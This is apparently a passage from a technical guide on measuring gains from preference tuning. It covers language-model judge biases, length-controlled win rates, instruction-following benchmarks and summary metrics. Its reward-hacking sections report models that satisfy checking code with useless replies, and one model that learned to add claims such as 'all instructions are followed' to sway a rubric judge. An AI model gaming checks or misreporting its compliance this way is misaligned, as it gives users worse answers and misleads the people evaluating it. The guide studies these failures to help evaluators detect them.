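A judge can pass these tests and still favour one of the models. For a comparison without ties,

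judge's win rate − human win rate = (false wins − false losses) / n

where a false win is a comparison that the judge awards to the model although people preferred the opponent. In an invented case, people and a judge both rate 200 comparisons for the untuned model and 200 for the tuned one. The judge disagrees with people on 40 comparisons in each set, so its agreement is 80% both times. For the untuned model, there are 20 false wins and 20 false losses, which cancel. For the tuned model, there are 30 false wins and 10 false losses, so the judge overstates its win rate, and hence the gain from tuning, by 10 points.

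The standard error of that 10-point estimate is about 4.4 points, so the true bias could be anywhere from 1 to 19 points. An evaluator can subtract the estimated bias from the judge's result on a larger set, but the corrected result will include the uncertainty in that estimate. Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that such corrections cannot reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates.

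### How much the choice of judge matters

Han and Kim had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of answers from nine models, where each pair had one vote from a Chatbot Arena user. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance but later dropped a sixth judge.

| Judge | Kappa with voters | Model pairs ranked as voters ranked them (of 36) | Same verdict in both orders | Bias towards its own company's models (points) |
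|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 30 | 89.4% | +10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 30 | 87.6% | +7.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 34 | 83.0% | −10.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 21 | 78.5% | −7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 34 | 85.8% | +15.5 |

The kappas are low partly because a single user's vote is noisy. Han and Kim also left out votes for a tie, so any tie a judge called counted as a disagreement. Much of this noise averages out in the rankings, where Haiku and Flash-Lite did well. For 22 of 23 pairs of models that voters clearly separated, these two judges needed only 25 verdicts to find the voters' favourite, while eight of the 23 pairs took 50 or more human votes. This is good evidence for using a well-chosen judge, since it can give the same answer as people from fewer comparisons.

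More data does not correct for a poorly chosen judge. At any sample size up to 100, Sonnet failed to settle on the voters' favourite for 6 of the 23 pairs, Opus for 8 and Luna for 16. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain some of its failures. Opus and Sonnet are larger than Haiku but agreed less with voters, so an evaluator cannot simply pick the most capable model. Opus and Sonnet may have applied stricter standards than casual users do, and it is impossible to tell from the votes who was right.

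Adding a second judge has limited benefit. Haiku and Flash-Lite come from different companies, but each reached one wrong conclusion, and it was the same one. A majority vote of all five judges ranked 32 of the 36 pairs correctly, fewer than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone. Han and Kim also tried requiring Luna to agree with one of those two judges. This removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions, but only 8 of the 23 pairs still had a result.

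*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that three model judges agreed with each other more than three human raters did when scoring legal reasoning for comprehensiveness (alpha of 0.41 against 0.09). Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The human raters' disagreement accounts for some of this weak correlation, because it makes their average a poor standard. Still, the judges' agreement with each other was no evidence that they had measured what the human raters had in mind. Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, made a related point when it rejected a claim about its leaderboard that rested on an experiment with Arena-Hard, which uses a model as judge and no human labels.

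### Position

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of the method, found that most judges favoured the first answer. This bias can create a false gain because order matters most when two answers are close. Suppose the evaluator always shows the model's answer first, and the judge picks the first answer whenever it has no clear preference. If those cases make up 20% of comparisons before tuning and 40% after, the model's win rate is 10 points too high before tuning and 20 points too high after, compared with splitting them evenly. The measured gain from tuning is therefore 10 points too high.

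Judging both orders turns most of these cases into ties. The evaluator should report the number of ties, because a growing share of ties pulls the win rate towards 50% even if the model keeps winning the clear comparisons.

### Length and length-controlled win rates

Preference tuning often makes answers longer, so a judge that favours length will exaggerate the gain from tuning, and also the loss if later training shortens the answers again. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University in which changing the length of answers reversed GPT-4o's choice 36.6% of the time, and rewriting them as comprehensive lists reversed it 39.4% of the time.

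*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is better. This check also works for text. For example, a judge that is right 85% of the time when the longer answer is better and 65% of the time when the shorter answer is better has a length bias of 20 percentage points.

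The best-known correction comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. The original AlpacaEval had no length correction because people showed a similar preference for length in the early data. Once it became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference much further than they could have exploited people's. Like Stiennon and colleagues' length adjustment for human votes, the correction starts with a logistic regression, here fitted to the judge's verdicts:

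log-odds that model m beats baseline b = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ

The first term is the difference in general quality between the two models. In the second, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so doubling an already long answer adds little. In the third term, γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x, and the ψ values are how much that difficulty affects each model.

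To get the length-controlled win rate, the evaluator sets the length term to zero, computes the probability of a win on each instruction and averages the results. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose two models are equally good, φ is 0.8 and one model's answers are longer by one standard deviation. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, which gives the model with longer answers a 65% win rate. With the term set to zero, its win rate is 50%.

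In the original experiments, a version of GPT-4 Turbo had a raw win rate against its own standard answers of 22.9% when the prompt asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it asked for as much detail as possible. The correction narrowed that range to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The models that dropped furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF, perhaps because their developers had tuned them towards longer answers.

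Someone could game the correction by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaving only its best ones at full length, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data clearly support a large value, which reduced the gamed win rate to 12.2%.

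That penalty causes a problem in before-and-after comparisons. If tuning makes every answer longer by about the same amount, the length term is nearly constant, and the regression can't separate its effect from the difference in quality. The penalty then assigns most of the combined effect to quality, so the corrected win rate still contains much of the length bias. A more reliable test is to prompt both checkpoints for answers of a fixed length and judge those.

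No method has clearly replaced length-controlled AlpacaEval. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still used its regression, and *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reported both raw and corrected win rates. But newer work has questioned this kind of correction. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, notes that length corrections often go too far. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias differs between model families, so a correction fitted to one judge may not suit another. A large gap between raw and corrected win rates is a good reason to have human raters judge those comparisons.

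### Self-preference

Judges may also favour answers from their own model or its relatives. The last column of the table above shows how many more points each judge gave its own company's models than voters did. Opus's bias of 10.1 points is about as large as AlpacaFarm's whole gain from preference tuning, and Flash-Lite's bias of 15.5 points is larger. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, while the Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 judges ranked it fourth. A judge from another company can also be biased, as Luna favoured Anthropic's models by 24.5 points.

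A judge can appear to favour its own answers without being biased towards them. A model that is good at a task may prefer its own answers because they are better, and *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used mathematics, factual questions and code to separate such cases from harmful favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge that can't answer a question may also pick its own wrong answer because it judges answers to that question badly, whoever wrote them. Summaries and open-ended instructions have no answer key, so testing for bias there requires human ratings of the same outputs. *Play Favorites* (2025) used such ratings and still found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were biased towards their own outputs, while Llama models rated their own faithfulness too low.

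When both checkpoints come from the same base model, a judge's bias toward that family affects both win rates and partly cancels. The bias is a greater problem when the tuning data comes from the judge's family. Li et al. (2026) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges favour student models related to them, and that this is harder to detect than other biases. If the tuning used GPT-written answers or GPT-labelled preferences, the tuned model may have picked up habits that a GPT judge scores highly, while the untuned model has not. The judge should come from a family that contributed nothing to the training data.

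### Similarity to human text

Many summarisation tests compare a model's summary with a human-written reference. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that language-model judges rarely choose the reference, and least often when the two summaries share few words.

The team took articles from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum whose human summaries had 95 to 105 words, and had models write summaries of about 100 words, which kept length from affecting the results. Nine judge models with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters then compared human and machine summaries in both orders, making over 94,000 judgments. The prompt asked for the best summary without giving any criteria. The team measured similarity as the average of four scores that count shared words and short phrases. To get more examples with high similarity, they also had models rephrase the human summaries while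 keeping long phrases.

All but the smallest judge preferred machine summaries more strongly as the summaries being compared became less similar. This held even for summaries from a model with 1 billion parameters. When the summaries were very similar, the judges more often chose based on the order of the summaries, with larger judges tending to choose the last one and smaller judges the first.

It is less certain that this is a bias, because the experiment had no human votes on the same pairs. The human summaries may really have been worse, as Stiennon and colleagues found for some CNN/DailyMail references. A judge would also naturally show little preference between a summary and a close rephrasing of it. The judges were small models, so the result may not extend to the strongest current ones.

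The pattern still matters when measuring gains from preference tuning, because tuning moves a model away from the human summaries it imitated during SFT. A judge with this tendency would raise the tuned model's win rate against the references even if people saw no improvement. This could have added to the gains that Karouzos and colleagues measured with their judge on Reddit and news. An evaluator can test for it by comparing the tuned model's summaries with a fixed model's instead of the references, or by collecting human votes on pairs with low and high similarity and checking whether the judge's error differs between them.

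### What judges reward compared with people

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, introduced a method called PROFILE that compares the qualities behind human and model preferences. For each pair of texts, it records which one people or the model preferred, and which one had more of some factor, such as length, number of facts or coverage of the source. The score of a factor is

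(pairs where the preferred text has more of it − pairs where it has less) / all pairs, including ties

A score near 1 means the preferred text nearly always has more of the factor, and a score near 0 means the factor hardly matters. The team ranked the factors by these scores, once for people and once for each model, and compared the rankings. The human preferences came from existing data, including Reddit TL;DR for summaries and questions about academic life for instruction following.

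The team studied models as writers and as judges. To study them as writers, they asked each model for answers that would deserve scores from 1 to 5 and treated the higher-scoring ones as the model's preference. In summaries, people cared most about whether the text matched the intent and formality of the post, and length came fifth. Length came first for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. In instruction following, people cared most about whether the answer addressed the question, while length again came first for both models. For a post about an unpaid $500 gas bill, GPT-4o's "score 5" summary had 93 words and mentioned that the writer was new to Reddit, but people preferred its 61-word "score 3" summary.

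GPT-4o matched human preferences much more closely when judging summaries than when writing them. It put 41 of the 45 pairs of factors in the same order as people did when judging, compared with 26 when writing. This supports using a model as a judge even when its own writing is too long. The experiment may overstate the difference, since asking for a "score 5" answer is an indirect way to find out what a model prefers to write. GPT-4o also measured several of the factors, which could favour it as a judge.

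However, a model with priorities similar to people's can still be a poor judge. A model from the Tulu 2.5 family ranked 37 of the 45 pairs of factors in the same order as people did, but agreed with them on only 52% of the summary comparisons, hardly better than chance. GPT-4o agreed on 78%. An evaluator can use a factor analysis to find out why a judge and people disagree, but should accept or reject the judge based on how well its verdicts match theirs.

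### When the score is worse than the judge's internal assessment

A judge model may also encode useful information about a summary that the score it gives does not reflect. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested this with two open 27-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. The models scored the 1,600 SummEval summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance.

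The team recorded each model's internal activations just before it gave a score. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into simpler features, and kept the few dozen that differed most between summaries experts had rated high and low. They then trained a simple statistical model, called a probe, to predict the expert rating from those features, using 1,280 summaries for training and 320 for testing. The table gives the alpha with the median expert rating.

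| Criterion | Gemma 3 score | Gemma 3 probe | Qwen 3.5 score | Qwen 3.5 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probe did better in seven of the eight cases, although the differences for relevance are small enough to be due to chance. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on expert ratings, while the judges were only prompted. To allow for this, Haldar and colleagues also trained a probe on the judge's output. This probe did better than the raw score but worse than the probe on the activations. Summaries of the same article, or from the same summariser, could appear in both the training and test sets, which may have helped the probes somewhat. The experiment doesn't show that these features affect the judges' scores.

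The probes need an open model and over a thousand expert ratings, at least at this scale, and Haldar and colleagues offer them as a way to diagnose a judge rather than to replace its scores. The fluency result suggests a simpler check, which is to compare judge and expert scores separately for each criterion. An alpha below zero means that the judge disagreed with experts more than chance would produce. The rubric asked for text without formatting problems, but all the SummEval summaries are in lower case, so the judges may have marked down good sentences for their missing capitals. Untrained human raters also had a negative alpha on fluency, at −0.39. An evaluator who finds this kind of mistake can reword the rubric. Otherwise, a model that changed its formatting during later training could seem to have become less fluent when its sentences were as good as before.

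## Checking instruction following with code and rubrics

Code can check some requirements without a judge model or a human rater. For example, a few lines of code can check whether an answer has fewer than 200 words, at almost no cost and with the same result every time. But an answer can meet every requirement that code can check and still be useless to the person who asked.

### How code scores a reply

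The documentation page *IFEval* in Inspect Evals, a public collection of model tests, shows a sample prompt with three constraints that code can check: a length in words (say, at least 300), no commas, and at least three highlighted sections. Separate functions, each returning pass or fail, count the words, search for a comma, and count the passages between asterisks, which mark emphasis in the Markdown formatting language.

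Suppose a model writes 340 words with four highlighted passages but opens with "Sure, here is the summary:". The comma in that opening breaks one constraint, so on the strict score the reply meets two of the three constraints.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, added a loose score to avoid penalising such slips. The program also tests the reply with its first line, last line or emphasis marks removed, in every combination. This gives eight versions, including the original, and a constraint counts as met if any version satisfies it. Here, removing the opening line also removes the only comma, so the reply passes all three constraints.

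The loose score can also be too generous. A reply slightly over a word limit may pass because the program dropped its first line. The program tests each constraint separately, so two constraints can pass on different versions of the reply even if no single version satisfies both. Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one, and an evaluator should report both. If later training only teaches a model to drop its opening pleasantries, the strict score will rise while the loose score barely changes.

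Either score can be calculated per constraint or per prompt. Per-constraint accuracy is the share of all constraints that the model satisfies, and per-prompt accuracy is the share of prompts on which it satisfies every constraint. In the original test, GPT-4's strict score was 83.6% per constraint and 76.9% per prompt.

If a model satisfies each of three constraints on 90% of prompts, and its failures are independent, it satisfies all three on 0.9³, or about 73%, of prompts. The figure would be 90% if all the failures fell on the same prompts, and 70% if no prompt had more than one failure.

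The retained share depends on whether accuracy is averaged per constraint or per prompt. Suppose per-constraint accuracy is 70% before preference tuning, 90% after it and 85% after later training. The retained share is then 0.75 per constraint. If constraints fail independently, the per-prompt share is 0.70 for prompts with three constraints and 0.53 for prompts with ten. The model has changed by the same amount in each case, so the choice of average should also be fixed in advance.

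### Five benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts with 25 types of constraints on things such as keywords, length, language, letter case and punctuation. Scores are now close to the ceiling. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) found that some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%.

Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that many models had overfitted to those 25 types, since some developers generate training data from IFEval's list. Their benchmark, IFBench, attaches 58 new types of constraint to 300 previously unreleased prompts from real users. One constraint requires the response to contain two statements for every question. The open 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, after its DPO stage, scored 81.1% on IFEval and 25.5% on IFBench.

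That gap overstates the overfitting, because the team also chose the new constraints to be hard. A separate experiment gives cleaner evidence of overfitting. The team trained models on familiar constraint types but changed the number ranges, for example using limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20. These models consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the same range as the test.

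Code can't check whether a reply keeps a friendly tone or follows a requirement the user gave six messages earlier. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics for such requirements. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria that a judge applies one at a time. Experts wrote all 1,645 prompts and their rubrics. The prompts cover complex single requests, requirements carried over from earlier in a conversation, and system prompts, which are standing instructions a developer gives the model before the user's first message.

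One of the team's rubrics, for a request about hiking trails, has seven criteria, including recommending five to eight hikes, ordering them by duration and replacing two trails from the previous answer. A human rater found that one reply met six of them but put its headers in bold without the required italics and underlining. AdvancedIF gives credit only when a reply meets every criterion, so a reply like this would score zero. The team also kept only prompts on which a model had failed, so scores are probably lower than they would be on everyday requests.

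IFEval and IFBench give no credit for doing the main task. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this with 784 document-drafting tasks. Most come with an outline, and each constraint applies to one section, such as "written in German" for the history section. Code checks some constraints, while a judge checks whether each section covers the content it should. Following the outline counts for only 10% of the score, so a well-formatted document with no content scores close to zero.

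*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can go against their training. Its 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, call for things that example answers in training rarely contain, such as code without comments, deliberately wrong answers, or advice with no lists or paragraph breaks. A version of Qwen3 that answers without first reasoning at length ranked fifth on IFEval but at least eight places lower on Inverse IFEval. All the models had been fine-tuned, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from trained habits and how much from the strangeness of the requests.

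| Benchmark | Prompts | Checked by | Recent score | Model and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 | Code | 89.9% | Llama 4 Maverick, November 2025 |
| IFBench | 300 | Code | 83.3% | Grok 4.3, November 2026 |
| AdvancedIF | 1,645 | Judge with expert rubrics | 77.9% | GPT-5, November 2025 |
| LIFT | 784 | Code and judge | 90% | Kimi K3, October 2026 |
| Inverse IFEval | 1,012 | Judge | 75.7% (English) | o3, 2026 paper |

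LIFT gives partial credit but AdvancedIF doesn't, so we can't use these scores to tell which benchmark is harder. The AdvancedIF figure is also a year old. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a website that tracks benchmark results, listed an AdvancedIF score of 85.0% for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1.

The IFBench score comes from Artificial Analysis's *IFBench Benchmark*, where the top score has hardly moved since May 2026, when it was 82.9%. Models rank differently on IFBench than on general ability. In May, Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reported that three recent Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall index.

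Model rankings on LIFT also depend on the type of task. GPT-5.5 ranked first of nine models on tasks with an outline, scoring 0.96, but fifth on tasks where every constraint applies to the whole document, scoring 0.71. Other benchmarks usually use the second type, so a model's rank on them may be a poor guide to how well it follows section-by-section instructions.

### Replies that pass and answer nothing

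In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave current models the IFBench requests with and without their constraints. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation, which three judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The checking code gave this reply full marks, but the judges gave it 2.00.

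Pyatkin and colleagues show a similar case from one of their own models. A user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. The prompt also required at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted sections. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never mentioned a price.

Some benchmarks screen out the worst of these replies. In *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, a reply scores zero if it is incoherent, highly repetitive or in the wrong language, however many constraints it meets. That rule would catch the flower-shop answer but might miss the five numbers.

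Among the models Yoon and colleagues tested, those that satisfied more constraints tended to get lower quality ratings. This is partly unavoidable, because the judges ignored the constraints and rated only how well each reply answered the request. A summary in which every word must start with the next letter of the alphabet will be worse than one without that rule. A model may score low on IFBench because it prioritised the request over an awkward constraint. The quality ratings are more informative for comparing two checkpoints of the same model on the same prompts.

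### Constraint training and preference scores

The checking code can also supply the reward in training, a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the Tülu model, after its DPO stage, on ordinary instructions with several constraints added. Replies that satisfied more constraints received a higher reward. In a second version, a reply that satisfied at least one constraint received a bonus if a general reward model rated it above a threshold and a penalty if it did not. The last column of the table is a win rate from a language-model judge.

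| Tülu 3 8B model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| After SFT and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Then constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Then constraint training with a reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

DPO had raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 21.1 points, and 8.9 of those points remained after constraint training, a retained share of 0.42. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but it is large relative to the gain from preference tuning. Scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two points, so the large decline was not general.

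Adding the reward model raised the retained share to 0.91, but the model kept only 4.5 of the 19.1 points that constraint training had added on IFBench. This trade-off is too large to ignore, even though the two runs are not perfectly matched. The second stopped after 1,100 steps, while the team's runs averaged about 2,000.

The same pattern appears in other models. Yoon and colleagues applied constraint training to five setups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 44.9 while a judge's quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. They also compared three pairs of public OLMo 3 checkpoints, before and after reinforcement learning that included constraints. In every pair, the later model satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. That training covered other tasks too, so the constraints may not be the only cause.

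Yoon and colleagues found that quality fell by 1.26 points on prompts that the model passed both before and after training, compared with 2.05 points on prompts that it newly passed. Much of the loss therefore came without any improvement in constraint following, which might have justified it.

Shorter replies explain part of the fall. When Goldstein and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Pyatkin and colleagues' constraint data, its median reply shrank from 114 words to 28.5, then to 18 with further training. Some replies contained little more than the required words. The judges' preference for longer answers may therefore exaggerate the loss.

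A stronger KL penalty gives little help. In the smallest model that Yoon and colleagues trained, raising β from 0.001 to 0.05 brought quality back to its original level, but the IFBench score then rose only from 22.2 to 23.0. Their own method asks how probable the original model would find a reply if the prompt contained only the request. A reply that passes at least one check earns a bonus if its probability lies between two reference points:

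- the probability of the original model's reply to the request with the constraints
- the probability of its reply to the request alone

A reply below this range gets the ordinary reward but no bonus, and a reply above it gets no reward. The upper limit is necessary because the most probable text is often repetitive. When the team rewarded high probability without a limit, the small model's replies grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and quality fell by half. With both limits, average quality across the five setups stayed at 4.59 and the IFBench score reached 34.6. The IFBench gain was less than half that from plain constraint training, but it came without the loss of quality.

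Goldstein and colleagues instead included the main task in the reward. Training on their data raised the Qwen model's LIFT score from 0.42 to 0.82 without shortening its replies. On AdvancedIF, the model gained 0.9 points, whereas the model trained on Pyatkin and colleagues' data lost 1.8. These differences are small, and the two datasets also differ in topic and format, so the AdvancedIF scores are weaker evidence for the method than the fact that the replies did not get shorter.

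### How reliably judges verify constraints

Rubrics widen what an evaluator can check, but they again rely on a judge that makes errors. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured those errors on 842 instructions and 6,011 replies from 16 models. People, or scripts where possible, decided whether each reply met each constraint, and judges then answered the same questions.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the judge's verdicts of a given kind that were right and the share of true cases it found. The last column shows how well the judge's scores ranked several replies to the same instruction, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

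| Rater | F1, constraint met | F1, constraint violated | Ranking correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human raters | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The first column makes the judges look better than they are. About 75% of the constraints were met, so a judge that labelled every constraint "met" would score roughly 0.85, the same as Llama 3.3. The second column is more useful because evaluators need judges to find violations. Even the human raters scored only 0.74 there, which shows that some constraints are hard to judge. Newer judges may do better than these, most of which date from 2025.

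Judges were most accurate on constraints about numbers and format, and least accurate on style and on whether a reply suited the situation. Code can check many of the number and format constraints. An evaluator who uses code wherever possible should therefore expect the judge to be less accurate on the remaining constraints than its overall accuracy suggests.

GLM-4.6 ranked replies better when it checked a list of constraints one by one (a correlation of 0.42) than when it compared whole replies (0.27). Taking the majority of five verdicts per constraint raised the 0.42 to 0.48. Wen, Niu and colleagues also found that judges did worse on replies from stronger models, so in a before-and-after test a judge may be less reliable for the better checkpoint.

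All-or-nothing scoring magnifies small judging errors. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that a reply meets, and its errors are independent, a reply that meets all ten of a prompt's criteria will pass only 74% of the time. Such errors lower the scores of good models most, so a real gain looks smaller. Reporting the share of criteria met alongside the all-or-nothing score makes this distortion easier to notice.

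A judge can also be swayed by what a reply claims about itself. When He and colleagues trained a model against a rubric judge, the model began adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies. They fixed this by training a better judge and adding two criteria, one against such claims and one against replies that break off early. An evaluator can add both criteria to any rubric.

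Zhang and colleagues raised judging accuracy on Inverse IFEval from 88% to 98% by picking the most accurate judge and prompt layout for each type of question and giving the judge worked examples. If they measured the final accuracy on the same replies they used to make these choices, the 98% figure is somewhat too high.

### Choosing a set for a before-and-after test

A benchmark should leave room for the model's starting score to rise or fall. He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick with rubric rewards and raised its AdvancedIF score from 51.4% to 58.1%. Its IFEval score went from 89.9% to 90.0%, so someone who ran only IFEval would have concluded that the training did nothing.

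A retained share is also meaningful only if the original gain is clear. DPO raised the Tülu model's IFBench score by 4.8 points. With 300 prompts, the standard error of that gain is about 3.4 points if the two scores are treated as independent, so the gain may be mostly noise. The 8.3-point gain on IFEval is less likely to be noise, since its standard error is about 2.6 points.

For two scores near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for their difference is about ±8 points on IFBench (300 prompts) and ±3.4 points on AdvancedIF (1,645 prompts). Pairing the results by prompt may narrow these intervals. Averaging scores over several replies per prompt also helps, and Goldstein and colleagues used eight.

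The constraints must be new to the model at both checkpoints. If the later training data contain IFEval-style constraints, a higher IFEval score reflects practice on those types and could hide a loss of general ability. IFBench is safer, although its creators also released a training set in the same style. When the training data are unknown, the evaluator can write a few dozen private constraints, including familiar types with unusual numbers.

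The set should also resemble the model's intended use. AdvancedIF suits an assistant that holds long conversations under a system prompt, and LIFT suits one that drafts reports. Inverse IFEval is a useful addition when tuning has given a model strong habits that users need to be able to switch off, such as answering everything in bullet points.

Whichever set the evaluator picks, they should report a quality score alongside the constraint score. The simplest way to get one is to show raters or a judge the request without its constraints, along with both checkpoints' replies, and ask which reply answers it better. The evaluator should report this win rate separately for prompts where both checkpoints passed, as well as the median reply length. If the constraint score has risen while that win rate and the length have both fallen, the model has probably learned to satisfy the checker while giving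 users worse replies.

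## Scoring summaries automatically

A few lines of code can check that a summary has fewer than 50 words, but not that it includes the right content. Automatic scores therefore compare the summary with a human-written summary, the source document, or the human choices that a reward model has learned to predict. All of these scores need little enough compute to run on every checkpoint, but some stop working once preference tuning has made the summaries good.

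### Overlap with a reference summary

ROUGE, the traditional measure, counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the definition, which in words is

ROUGE-N = N-word phrases shared with the reference / all N-word phrases in the reference

ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the reference. All three favour long summaries. Evaluators therefore often report an F-measure, which also accounts for how much of the summary occurs in the reference.

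Suppose a Reddit user summarises their post as "The landlord kept my deposit after I moved out", and two models summarise the same post.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner refuses to return the security money from my old flat | 2/9 = 0.22 | 0/8 = 0 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| I kept the deposit after my landlord moved out | 9/9 = 1.00 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 5/9 = 0.56 |

The first summary is a good paraphrase, but it shares only "the" and "my" with the reference. The second has the wrong person keeping the money, yet it reuses all nine of the reference's words and scores higher on every version of ROUGE. The F-measure doesn't fix this, since for single words it gives the paraphrase 0.20 and the false summary 1.00.

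BERTScore reduces the problem with paraphrases. It uses the language model BERT to turn each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning in context. It then measures how similar the two texts' embeddings are, so "owner" can count as close to "landlord". According to the same guide, BERTScore correlates better with human judgments than ROUGE does.

Heavy rewording lowers a summary's BERTScore. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025), GPT-4o's summaries of SummEval articles had a BERTScore F-measure of only 0.41 against 11 human references. The researchers still considered the summaries good, because earlier work had found that BERTScore underrates summaries that reword the source heavily. A fall in BERTScore after preference tuning may therefore mean only that the model rewords more than it did before.

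### Why ROUGE fails on better summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tested how often several automatic metrics matched a rater's preference between two summaries. Both summaries came from the same model, which made the test harder than telling a good model from a bad one.

| Measure | Smaller SFT model | Larger SFT model | Larger feedback model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
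| Reward model (6.7 billion parameters) | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Length | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |

ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on the SFT models' summaries, but only about 50% of the time on the feedback model's, which is no better than chance. Length alone predicted raters' judgments better than ROUGE did. The reward model's agreement with raters also fell, but at 62% it was still clearly above chance.

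Part of this decline arose because raters agreed with each other less often on the feedback model's summaries. If raters make mistakes independently, the fall in their agreement from 70.8% to 60.4% would by itself shrink any measure's lead over 50% by about 30%. The reward model would drop from 69.7% to about 64%, close to what the team measured. ROUGE would drop only to about 55%, so it seems to have lost some real accuracy as well, although the large margin of error on the raters' agreement makes this uncertain.

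One likely reason is that ROUGE mostly detects bad summaries. Suppose that in 20% of pairs one summary is garbled or off topic, and that ROUGE scores the better summary higher in 85% of those pairs but does no better than chance on the rest. Its overall agreement is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 50%, or 57%. If tuning then eliminates the garbled summaries, agreement falls to 50%, even though ROUGE has not changed.

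Similarity to the references is also a less reliable measure once a model writes better summaries than the references, because moving closer to them will often make its summaries worse. This applies to the larger feedback model, whose summaries raters preferred to the Reddit users' own, even after the adjustment for length.

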